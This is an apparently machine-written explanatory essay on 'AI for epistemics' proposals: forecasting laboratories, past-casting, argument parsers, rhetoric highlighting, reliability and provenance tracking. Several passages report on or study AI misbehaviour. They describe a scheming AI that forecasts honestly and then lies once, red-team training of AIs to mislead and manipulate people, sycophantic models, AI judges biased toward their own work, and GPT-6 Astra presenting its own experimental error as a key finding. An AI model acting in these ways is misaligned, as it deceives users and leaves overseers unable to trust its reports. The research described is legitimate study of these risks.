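# How AI-for-epistemics writers envision AI systems judging arguments and evidence

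## What AI for epistemics is and why its advocates think it matters

Epistemics refers loosely to how people gather evidence, weigh arguments, choose whom to believe and change their minds. AI for epistemics is work on AI systems and tools that help people find out what is true and decide what to trust. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, two of its main writers, define it in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) to cover both the answers that AI systems give and the reasoning of the people who use them. The field therefore includes a bot that puts sensible probabilities on election results and a browser extension that shows where a statistic came from.

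In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on Forethought's website, Finnveden separates "understanding" (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) from "building" new technologies. Finnveden wants AI to improve at understanding relative to building, so coding assistants and robot controllers mostly fall outside AI for epistemics. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and Finnveden suspects that better understanding might reduce the danger.

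Any system that grades arguments or evidence needs something to grade against. Ground truth is an independent answer that people can use to check a judgement. An election forecast can be checked on election night, and code can be checked by running it, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think is part of the reason AI coding agents are so good. A philosophical clarification may never have a ground truth, because a reader can be satisfied without understanding anything better. Developers then have to use a stand-in, such as readers' approval. Stand-ins are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops measuring what people wanted it for once they optimise it. If a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings of its explanations, good ratings and correct explanations go together at first. With enough training, the assistant also learns what makes a wrong explanation convincing, and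 its ratings keep rising after its accuracy has stopped improving. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden use the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases where such a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they fail to detect.

The proposals would have AI judge texts, claims, speakers and other AI models. It would assess a text's reasoning, including whether the wording suggests more than the evidence supports, and trace the evidence behind a single claim back to the original data. It could judge a speaker's record by checking a pundit's old predictions against what happened. It could also test whether another AI model flatters its users or favours the company that made it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a tool for each of these.

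### The writers

Finnveden's *Project ideas* appeared in January 2024 as part of a series on what to do if transformative AI (AI that could automate almost all economically relevant work) arrives within about ten years. Finnveden credits Carl Shulman with many of its ideas. The longer essay on what matters in the field followed in August.

Cotton-Barratt is a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics who used to work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's author page. Since 2025 Cotton-Barratt has written a series of articles for Forethought with Lizka Vaintrob, Oliver Sourbut, Rose Hadshar and Finnveden. Forethought is a nonprofit company in Oxford that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI and is funded by private donations, according to its *About us* page.

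The Future of Life Institute Podcast introduced Sourbut as a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation. The Foundation incubates new organisations and large projects, while the Institute does advocacy, policy work and grant-making. The Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the two as affiliated organisations with a shared mission. In 2025 the Foundation funded a fellowship in which people built prototypes. In 2026 it ran a competition for AI-assisted ways of investigating hard questions, *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, and in October it announced more than $200,000 in awards. Ben Goldhaber, another of the field's writers, had left the Foundation by the time the competition opened.

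All these people write together, comment on each other's drafts and thank each other in print. Their agreement is some evidence for their views, but it is closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

### Unforced errors

The most ambitious argument for the field concerns catastrophes. Hardly anyone with power wants AI systems to seize control from humanity, and very few people want humanity to die out. Finnveden infers that most of the risk of either outcome comes from "unforced errors", in which people bring on the disaster because they underestimated the danger. Finnveden's own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Beliefs are well calibrated when things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) A few people might want extinction, but Finnveden strongly suspects that the rest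 could stop them.

The estimate is a personal one, not based on data. Its weak point is the assumption that people who know about a danger will avoid it, which Finnveden discusses in footnotes to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay. Two states may race to build powerful AI because each fears losing to the other about as much as it fears an AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values victory at 100, defeat at 50 and takeover at 0, and that it will win if it races, unless a takeover happens, but will certainly lose if it holds back. Even a perfectly informed government would then prefer to race until the risk of takeover reached 50%. Both states would do better by agreeing to stop, and Finnveden is "decently optimistic" that they would if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more. Finnveden also grants that a country engaged in nuclear-style brinkmanship might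 rationally accept a small chance of extinction, but doubts that most of the risk comes from such cases. The argument therefore depends on some ability to make deals as well as on accurate beliefs. Better epistemics would help with deals, since parties who agree on the facts have less to negotiate, but it would not provide trust or enforcement.

The Future of Life Foundation made a similar case when it announced its fellowship in May 2025, but also included coordination. It argued that leaders in a fast-moving situation may be disoriented, misread the situation, or fail to act together.

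In *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, Goldhaber imagines AI systems themselves warning against an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If governments and companies come to rely on AI for policy analysis, and an uncontrolled explosion is a likely result of what they are doing, sound AI advisers should notice and advise against it. Goldhaber calls this a "fake story" about how things might go and lists ways it could fail. Developers have an incentive to train such worries out of their models. A model that flatters its users will not press an unwelcome warning on them. And if different models give different advice, cautious groups will listen to the models that advise caution while the others race ahead.

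Finnveden says one of the best arguments for waiting is that later AI could presumably do this work better. The reply is that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing these problems before or after it becomes capable of causing them, so speeding up the analysis could matter a great deal. Some opportunities may also be temporary. A trusted institution needs years to build its reputation. On many controversial subjects, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour, so people on opposite sides could still agree to give those methods weight. Once the methods produce answers, people who dislike them have a reason to call the methods unreliable. Finnveden notes in the later essay that, as an exception, people will distrust a new method from the outset if it resembles an old one whose results have already contradicted their views.

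### When lying stops paying

Forethought's *Design Sketches* add an argument about incentives that would hold even without any danger of AI takeover. Forethought compares honesty to corruption, which can stay low in some societies and high in others because each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, people disapprove of the exceptions, and suspicious statements are often worth investigating. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that nobody remarks on it, liars face few consequences, and lying is often the sensible choice. Forethought expects most of the benefit of its tools to come from speakers who behave differently because they know others can check their statements, and less from readers who look things up.

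Making statements easier to check can deter lying even when very few readers check them, as a small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows. If a lie gains the liar 10 and exposure loses them 50, the liar can expect 10 − 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. The lie therefore leaves the liar worse off, on average, when *p* is above 20%. Few readers have to check for the chance to get that high, as long as one successful check is enough to expose the lie to everybody. If 1,000 people read a statement and each independently has one chance in 4,000 of checking it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 22%.

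The penalty of 50 assumes a society that already disapproves of lying. Where lying is unremarkable, the penalty for exposure might be only 8, and lying would be worthwhile even if discovery were certain. Better detection alone would not move such a society out of its low-honesty equilibrium; audiences would also have to start caring about lies. False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If a checker labels honest speakers as liars 15% of the time, they face an expected penalty of 7.5, and lying stops being worthwhile only once a liar's chance of exposure passes 35%. An inaccurate judge can therefore leave the incentives roughly unchanged, however many statements it examines.

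Forethought thinks a previously stable balance could shift because new technology changes the factors that maintain it, above all the cost of monitoring. It also thinks an honest society would be safer in several ways. For instance, ambitious people would find it harder to gain power by manipulating opinion, and the public could more easily see which activities were creating a risk of catastrophe.

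### The good, the bad and the ugly

AI makes monitoring cheaper, but some of its other effects on epistemics work in the opposite direction. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt describe three sets of forces in *AI impacts on epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, which Forethought published in April 2026.

Advocates expect the benefits to come from AI that thinks more cheaply and quickly than people do and can spread knowledge beyond the specialist communities where much of it now stays. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt imagine forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, available on demand, and readers who can see the full history of a claim in a few clicks. Finnveden had earlier noted that AI has an advantage over human experts because experimenters can control what it has seen, and so can test it repeatedly on questions whose answers are new to it.

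AI-for-epistemics writers worry partly about harm that nobody intends. Technology may change the world so fast that even the best tools cannot help people keep up. Plausible but wrong material may accumulate in subjects where checking is hard. People may withdraw into information that their AI systems have filtered for them, or lose the habit of thinking critically. Finnveden raised a less obvious worry in a January 2024 post. Until now, groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, but if AI takes over all their decisions, they could believe almost anything without losing power.

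In the "ugly" case, governments, companies or individuals could deliberately use AI to produce propaganda tailored to each reader, to cast doubt on institutions that help people understand events, or to monitor private communications so closely that people become afraid to think aloud. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt do not think this requires a malicious plan. A company might train a model on something like its own profits without considering how that biases the model's answers.

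They decline to predict which forces will win. Their claim is that an early lead in either direction tends to grow. People with good information and good tools can recognise what improves their reasoning and get more of it, while people with bad ones cannot tell which way improvement lies. They cite the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as upward spirals and cults as downward ones, since cults often make members cut contact with the friends and relatives who might question the group. AI adds two loops of its own. Developers train new models partly on what older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. And the first AI systems shape what users expect, which shapes what companies find it profitable to build. (Undeserved trust in an early tool can sustain itself in a similar way.)

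Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt concede that several things push back:

- Both directions take effort. People grow careless about protecting an information environment that works well, and anyone who wants to wreck one needs accomplices and provokes opposition.
- People adapt. Deceivers become subtler as their audiences get better at spotting them, and audiences who have lost trust invent new ways of checking.
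- Complexity and plain uncertainty limit how good epistemics can get.
- People are not infinitely suggestible, and foreign countries, other communities and the facts themselves limit how bad it can get.

They argue that AI reduces the effort people need to put in and changes the environment faster than people can adapt. They think epistemics could still become far better than it is today, but that the worst case may get worse if AI cuts people off from outside sources. So they conclude that epistemics is "decently likely" to become much better or much worse than at any time in history.

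The first half of that reply can be argued both ways, because cheap labour is also available to whoever is doing the checking. In a footnote, the writers suggest something similar: faked provenance (the chain of sources behind a claim) is hard to produce, so tools for tracing it might keep their advantage even after politicians had adapted to them. They add in the same footnote that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement, and admit that they haven't explored the matter deeply. The historical examples show that good and bad habits of thought can reinforce themselves. They are weaker evidence that a whole society can reach a tipping point, since a cult is a small group inside a larger society that mostly disagrees with it.

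Researchers outside this circle also describe these feedback loops. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) report that feedback between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, is already making ideas more uniform and may later cause fragmentation. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reports news which other AI systems then take in and spread. These accounts support the claim that the loops exist more than any claim about whether they make beliefs more or less accurate, since opinions can become more uniform and still be right. Yang and colleagues agree with Forethought that AI could greatly improve epistemics but will not do so by default.

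Readers of the LessWrong copy of the April article raised two further difficulties. One thought the task might be mostly about motivation, because people who feel threatened, or who find the truth too hard to make out, tend to fall back on loyalty to their group, and a better checking tool is of little use to someone who isn't trying to find out. The other pointed out that AI already thinks faster and knows more than any person, but that this had helped surprisingly little outside fields like mathematics and coding. This reader could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions. The reader's explanation was that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, which includes manipulating people with plausible arguments, and slowest in philosophy, economics and long-range strategy. Finnveden hopes for nearly the reverse order.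 Another commenter expected the gap to narrow because language models' ability to monitor their own reasoning was poor but improving, and developers were trying several ways to raise it.

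## Learning which arguments lead to truth, and the problem of questions without answers

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden outlines a plan for improving AI on questions where feedback is slow or missing. Researchers would first learn which ways of reasoning work on questions whose answers soon become known, then apply them to questions whose answers nobody can check. Finnveden divides forecasts into three ranges and expects AI systems to learn differently in each.

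### Three ranges of forecast

AI systems can produce their own training data for short-range forecasts, such as predictions of what tomorrow's newspaper will say. One model writes questions about the next day's news, a second gives probabilities, and a third reads the paper and records the answers. This takes computing power but hardly any human labour, so developers can generate enough questions to train an existing model further on forecasting. The model will pick up many rules of thumb that nobody could put into words, but that matters little at this range because there are plenty of results to show how often it is right. In 2024 Finnveden's main worry was that models might not yet be good enough to write and settle the questions easily.

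Forecasts of one to twelve months yield too few results for that kind of training, but Finnveden expects enough results to compare styles of reasoning. Researchers might tell some systems to start from how often similar events have happened, and others to argue from a historical analogy. They would have to check that each system followed its instructions, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They could then teach the more successful strategies to later models, for instance by training them on reasoning that had led to accurate forecasts.

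Finnveden assumes that there will be no results to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. People will have to judge those forecasts themselves, and they are supposed to learn what to reward from the medium-range experiments. Finnveden therefore wants the lessons in a form that people can read, such as "Arguments from analogy tend to work badly." A 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons nobody understands would not be a useful lesson, because nobody could tell whether those reasons still apply to a question about 2050.

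### Scoring a way of reasoning

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question. Suppose two strategies produce these invented forecasts:

| Question | Event happened? | Base rates: forecast | Base rates: score | Analogy: forecast | Analogy: score |
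|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.078 | | 0.133 |

The analogy strategy came closer on four of the five questions but has the worse average, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. The ranking would also have reversed if the third event had happened, with the base-rate strategy averaging 0.158 and the analogy strategy 0.013. Five questions provide almost no evidence about which strategy is better, which is one reason to want AI systems that can write and settle large numbers of questions.

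The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the true probability, as far as they can work it out. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast and is largest when *q* = 0.5. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, complains that Brier scores aren't adjusted for how hard the questions were. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same questions for both strategies.

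Calibration alone would be a weaker test. Two of the five events in the table happened, so someone who gave all five a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated with no idea which two to expect. That forecaster would score 0.24, barely better than someone who said 50% every time.

### Testing on the past

Medium-range forecasts can take a year to check, and ten-year forecasts take a decade. Finnveden suggests avoiding this wait with "past-casting", in which researchers train a capable model only on text from before some date and then ask it what happened next. Finnveden imagines models that have seen nothing from the last 3, 30 or possibly even 300 years. If this worked, researchers could score long-range reasoning directly, at least about the past.

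The main difficulty is keeping out information about later events. Publishers update old articles, so a page with an early date may reveal something that happened later. To date a page, researchers can look for it in old copies of the web, check its metadata or have an AI guess its age. Halawi and colleagues, who built a forecasting system in 2024, allowed it only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Finnveden thinks the dating need not be perfect, because mistaking an old page for a new one loses only a little evidence, and a new page that is very hard to recognise as new probably reveals little. The longest experiments would also need large amounts of AI-written text for training, and the models writing it would know about the present.

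Developers could also produce a series of models with different cut-off dates by training a model on data in chronological order and saving copies along the way. Nobody knows whether this would make the final model worse. Because developers must choose the order before an expensive training run begins, Finnveden wants small trials early. In their 2026 Forethought article, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden still give models with strict cut-offs as their example of what might be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting.

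Past-casting is little use for studying how AI advice affects human forecasters, because people cannot forget the last thirty years. Those experiments have to run in real time, which Finnveden takes as a reason to start them soon.

### Misleading people on purpose

An AI adviser could have the right answer and still argue for a wrong one. Finnveden therefore proposes two kinds of study on medium-range questions. In the first, researchers try to get the most accurate forecasts they can. In the second, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) makes the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers check whether the people it advises notice or end up with terrible forecasts.

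If people are fooled, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could mislead them about medium- and long-range questions. It could probably also mislead them about short-range questions in rare situations that it recognised as important. For example, an AI could forecast football results honestly for years and then lie once, when lying would serve its goals, so a good average score would not rule out deception. Finnveden also recommends Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people, study the techniques they use and learn to detect those techniques.

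Finnveden's broader aim is "asymmetric persuasion", where AI is much better at persuading people of true things than of just anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the claims an AI argues for are true, and that it convinces 80% of listeners when the claim is true and 30% when it is false. A convinced listener has a 73% chance of being right. Further training makes the AI more eloquent, so that it convinces 95% of listeners of true claims and 90% of false ones. A convinced listener now has only a 51% chance of being right, even though the AI convinces more listeners of true claims than before.

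Finnveden cites a "web of lies" test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, but those models are now more than two years old. Training for this asymmetry is difficult because developers can measure whether an AI has persuaded someone more easily than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Finnveden hopes that scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, will help. One method breaks an argument into small steps so that people can check some of them at random. Listeners could then become more sceptical of bare assertions and still accept an argument that had passed the checks.

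### A standard judge

People sometimes disagree about the answer to a question even after the event, such as whether a project has failed. Forecasting platforms can ask a person to decide, but then forecasters have to guess at that person's quirks. Gooen suggests naming a specific AI process as the judge in advance. "Will people generally consider project X a failure in 2026?" would become "Will this process, averaged over 20 runs in 2026, call project X a failure?" Forecasters could test the judge on made-up news stories beforehand to see how it would rule, so its final verdict should rarely surprise them.

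Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation in the judge's ratings but not bias. If the ratings of a project typically vary by 10 points from run to run, the average of 20 independent runs varies by only about 2 (10 divided by the square root of 20). If the judge rates projects run by large companies 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high. Gooen's scheme would still be useful, because it would let people score forecasts on subjects where they could not do so before. But a forecaster trained on the judge's ratings would learn to predict those ratings, including their bias.

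### Do the lessons carry over?

AI now forecasts well enough to make Finnveden's laboratory practical. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran between bots and professional forecasters. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. This result cannot prove that the two teams are equally good, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provides similar evidence from a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

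Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. This result fits Finnveden's assumption that some ways of forecasting with AI are much better than others. It does not show which habits of reasoning caused the difference, or whether they would help with a forecast for 2050.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers now need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions. One example is the conditional forecast, which might ask how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Adding a condition changes a question less than extending it from months to decades, so the result is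 evidence against forecasting skill transferring easily, at least for the models of 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

Causal questions are harder still. Voters often turn against a government when the economy is bad, and the economy may still be bad a year later. Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast could therefore link the opposition's victory to a bad economy that the new government did not cause. No real event shows what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. The Institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

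Alexander's third example is the progress of AI itself, which top forecasters have underestimated year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September. A single unlikely event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, and some experts deny that AI progress is an exception. If it is, Finnveden's programme has a serious problem, because Finnveden most wants to improve decisions about the development of powerful AI.

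### Clarifying and satisfying

All these questions have answers, even if some are out of reach. In philosophy and other conceptual research, no event will ever settle the questions, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden consider this the most worrying case of epistemic misalignment. They ask what makes a conceptual clarification "actually clarifying rather than just satisfying". People are poor judges of the difference at the time, so training AI on their approval is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The consequences could be very large, such as people handing over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreating digital minds that deserve moral concern.

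In a footnote, the two writers extend the worry to very long-run forecasts, which have answers that nobody can know yet. Finnveden's 2024 programme relied on human feedback for those forecasts. Lessons from medium-range forecasts would make that feedback better informed, but people could not use those lessons to check whether they were applying them correctly.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), thousands of scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the ratings, and telling a model to act as a scientist barely helped. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and agreed with the scientists about as consistently as human peer reviewers do. Developers can therefore teach an AI the taste of experts.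 But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings will presumably inherit that preference.

### When AI systems judge AI systems

Human judgement also gets relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the research. Developers will be tempted to let AI systems do the judging, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn that this leads to a regress. If one AI trains the next, subtle errors in the first may shrink or compound. As an illustration, suppose the first judge is wrong 2% of the time, and each new judge's error rate is the previous judge's multiplied by a fixed factor. After ten rounds, a factor of 0.7 brings the error rate below 0.1%, while a factor of 1.3 raises it to about 28%. Nobody can measure this factor for questions that have no ground truth.

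Better models alone may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study led by Jinming Yang, which tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could increase it. A chain of increasingly capable judges could therefore keep the same bias throughout.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden admit that they have no clear picture of a solution. They suggest looking for forms of self-play (AI systems improving by working with or against one another) that researchers have some reason to expect will lead towards the truth. In an earlier essay, Finnveden puts more hope in getting models to reveal what they already know. An AI trained to predict the stock market might develop excellent theories about the world but show its developers only prices. Researchers on "eliciting latent knowledge" are looking for ways to make a model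 report such theories honestly even when nobody can check them. Success would not provide ground truth in philosophy, but it would at least give people access to whatever insight the models had.

### Judging an unfamiliar paper

The LessWrong reader who could not get a trustworthy verdict from AI on a paper in an unfamiliar field thought AI was barely improving at this, if at all. The reader expected developers to extend training on automatically checkable tasks to the hard sciences, technology and short assignments. The reader's remaining hope was that this training would stall outside mathematics and coding, and that whatever replaced it would produce AI that reasons at least as well as people do where feedback is scarce. The commenter who expected models to get better at monitoring their own reasoning thought they could improve without a new kind of training. Another commenter thought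 most of the work was checking sources and piecing evidence together, which requires less insight from the AI.

Tests by the research group Epoch AI support part of the complaint. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. In one example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The data were accurate, but Astra's interpretation would have misled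 anyone who relied on it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. However, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Making a basic chart takes much less judgement than deciding whether a paper's conclusions are reasonable.

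In political economy, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The LessWrong reader wanted to know whether a paper's conclusions were reasonable, which depends more on the study's design than on the choice of question. On that evidence, AI may be closer to giving that reader a useful verdict than Epoch's results suggest.

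None of these studies measured how often an AI's verdict on an unfamiliar paper is right. Researchers could measure this in experimental fields by asking the AI how likely each result is to replicate, then computing the Brier score of its forecasts after other scientists repeat the experiments. This wouldn't work for a philosophy paper, which has no experiment to repeat.

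## Tools that grade texts and speakers, and records that leave the weighing to readers

*Hackathon categories*, the brief for a hackathon in March 2025, includes an "argument parser" to help readers see what a paper's argument consists of, even if they cannot get a trustworthy verdict on it. Writers often mix assumptions, evidence and inferences, and many want to persuade more than to explain. The parser would use a language model to restate a text in plainer, more neutral language, label each component and lay out the chain of inference.

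### Taking an argument apart

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented letter: "The Mill Road bus lane has been a disaster. Shop takings fell 8% in the year after it opened. The council should scrap it before it kills the high street." A parser might return:

- Evidence: takings fell 8% in the year after the lane opened.
- Inference: the lane caused the fall.
- Unstated assumptions: takings would otherwise have held up, and they will keep falling if the lane stays.
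- Value: the shops' takings matter more than faster buses.
- Conclusion: the council should scrap the lane.
- Unclear: whether "disaster" refers to anything besides takings.

The last line meets the brief's requirement that the parser have "epistemic modesty" about its own reading and mark where a text leaves the writer's assumptions or inferences unclear. Without this modesty, a parser could easily be unfair, because it has to supply the assumptions that the writer leaves unstated. If it supplies a stronger one than the writer needs, such as that nothing except the lane affects takings, it makes a reasonable argument look foolish.

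A more ambitious parser would also check the assumptions against outside sources and catch subtler tricks, such as using one word in two senses. Goldhaber contributed a related idea to the brief, a tool that lists and checks a text's factual claims, linking each to the passage it came from. AI could also forecast how much settling each claim would reveal about the main argument, then check the most revealing claims most thoroughly. On Mill Road, whether takings fell by 8% or 7% matters much less than whether they also fell in streets without a bus lane.

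A shopkeeper and a bus passenger might accept every figure and still disagree about the lane. The brief's "crux finder" would interview two such people separately, draft an account of where and why they differ, show it to each, and revise it over several rounds.

### Flagging misleading sentences

The parser mostly describes how an argument works. Forethought's rhetoric highlighting would also point out what is wrong with it, while someone is reading. Minor faults would get a faint underline and more serious ones a colour, with a one-line explanation when the reader hovers over them. Forethought describes five steps, applied here to the letter:

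1. A model splits the text into claims, including implied ones such as "the lane caused the fall".
2. It retrieves the relevant passages from any work the text cites, along with other background. Suppose the letter took its figure from a council report, which adds that takings fell 7% across the whole city.
3. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, look for each type of fault. One finds selective quotation, and another finds loaded language in "kills the high street".
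4. The system estimates how much each fault matters. The missing 7% undermines the whole argument, while the loaded phrase only adds colour.
5. It decides which faults to show, according to how serious they are, how clearly it can explain them and whether it has already flagged something similar.

Writers could run the same system on their own drafts, much as programmers run software that catches common mistakes in code.

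Forethought roughly estimates that, at December 2025 prices, running the system on an hour's reading would cost $1 or more with a cheap model and could cost as much as hundreds of dollars with an expensive one. It assumes that someone reads 30 pages in an hour, at two minutes a page, and that each page has 20 sentences. If the system makes five model calls per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words), the total is 30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens. Forethought thinks 5,000 tokens per sentence is probably too high, but still concludes that most people couldn't afford to run the system on everything they read.

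Readers could share the cost, however. Each page takes 100,000 tokens, which cost $1 at $10 per million. That is expensive for one reader, but split among 10,000 readers it is only a hundredth of a cent each. This is consistent with the more optimistic view in Manifund's write-up of the 2025 event, *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, that models are now cheap enough to check every sentence of a document thoroughly.

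False alarms may be a harder problem than cost. Suppose 30 of the 600 sentences in an hour's reading are misleading, and the system catches 24 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 570. About 11 of its 35 flags, nearly a third, would then be false alarms. The fifth step could reduce this number by showing only the clearest cases, but the system would then miss more misleading sentences.

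Forethought expects the first users to be people whose work depends on critical reading, such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists. One first product it suggests is a button that answers "does the paper actually say that?" by showing a claim next to the passage it cites. Readers could catch many of the tool's mistakes because they would see both texts.

### Scoring speakers

Reliability tracking means scoring a person's or organisation's past statements to show how far to trust them on a topic. Forethought complains that pundits who make bold, wrong predictions face no consequences and make new ones. A general reputation is little help, since it mixes many qualities and is easier to manipulate.

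Forethought's tracker would first collect a speaker's public statements in a database. It would then take a sample of specific claims, date them and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the factual claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the speaker kept the promises on time. Finally, the tracker would combine the scores into a rating for each type of claim. An invented pundit's record might look like this:

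| Statement | Type | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment is at a ten-year high" | Fact | Official figures agree | 1 |
| "We spend more on debt interest than on schools" | Fact | Budget figures disagree | 0 |
| "The minimum wage rise cost jobs" | Fact | Economists disagree with one another | Controversial |
| "Interest rates will rise by June" | Prediction | They rose in May | 1 |
| "The finance minister will be gone by Christmas" | Prediction | The minister stayed | 0 |
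| "The steelworks will close by spring" | Prediction | It closed in February | 1 |
| "The housing market will crash next year" | Prediction | Prices fell 6% | 0.2 |
| "I will publish my own record every January" | Promise | It came out in February | 0.5 |

The housing prediction is hard to score because "crash" has no agreed meaning. Forethought's best guess is a weighted average across the plausible readings. Here the tracker gives 50% weight to a fall of at least 20%, 30% to a fall of at least 10%, and 20% to any fall at all. Only the last reading came true, so the prediction scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the pundit's average for predictions is 0.55. Someone who gave the last reading 60% weight would score the prediction at 0.6 and the pundit at 0.65. *Hackathon categories* describes a similar method for measuring how precisely AI models speak. An outright falsehood counts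 as one lie, and smaller lapses count as fractions of a lie, or "microlies".

When a factual claim is disputed, Forethought would let users name the sources they trust, mark the claim as controversial, or do both. In the table, the pundit scores 0.5 on facts if the tracker leaves out the minimum wage claim. A user whose trusted sources support the claim would see 0.67, and one whose sources reject it would see 0.33.

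Speakers could also try to improve their scores without becoming more reliable. If the pundit deleted the failed prediction about the finance minister before the tracker saved a copy, the average for predictions would rise from 0.55 to 0.73. Another pundit could get a perfect score by predicting only what everyone already expects. To counter both tactics, Forethought suggests also recording who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims. It also suggests leaderboards that combine trustworthiness with novelty, although somebody would have to decide what counts as interesting.

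Pundits with poor ratings might sue. Forethought thinks it would probably help to publish the method in full and make clear that the tracker only reports what the method produces. Publishing the method would let a pundit see how a rating was reached, but it wouldn't undo the damage from a wrong one.

The tracker also needs a large sample. If it scores 100 statements by someone who is right 70% of the time, its estimate of their accuracy will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish that person from someone who is right 66% of the time. Forethought estimates that checking one claim might take thousands of tokens. Checking 1,000 claims at 3,000 tokens each would take 3 million tokens, the same as an hour of rhetoric highlighting, and everyone who follows the pundit could use the result.

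### Following a claim to its source

Provenance tracing would show readers the citations, original data and methodological assumptions behind a claim, with a reliability score for each link in the chain, because even a speaker with a good record can repeat a bad statistic. The system would split documents into single claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as a matter of fact or of opinion. It would follow citations back to their origin and infer the likely source where a writer gives none. It would then calculate reliability from the quality of the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and checking for circular citations. Public databases would store the results, and people could endorse or dispute individual links.

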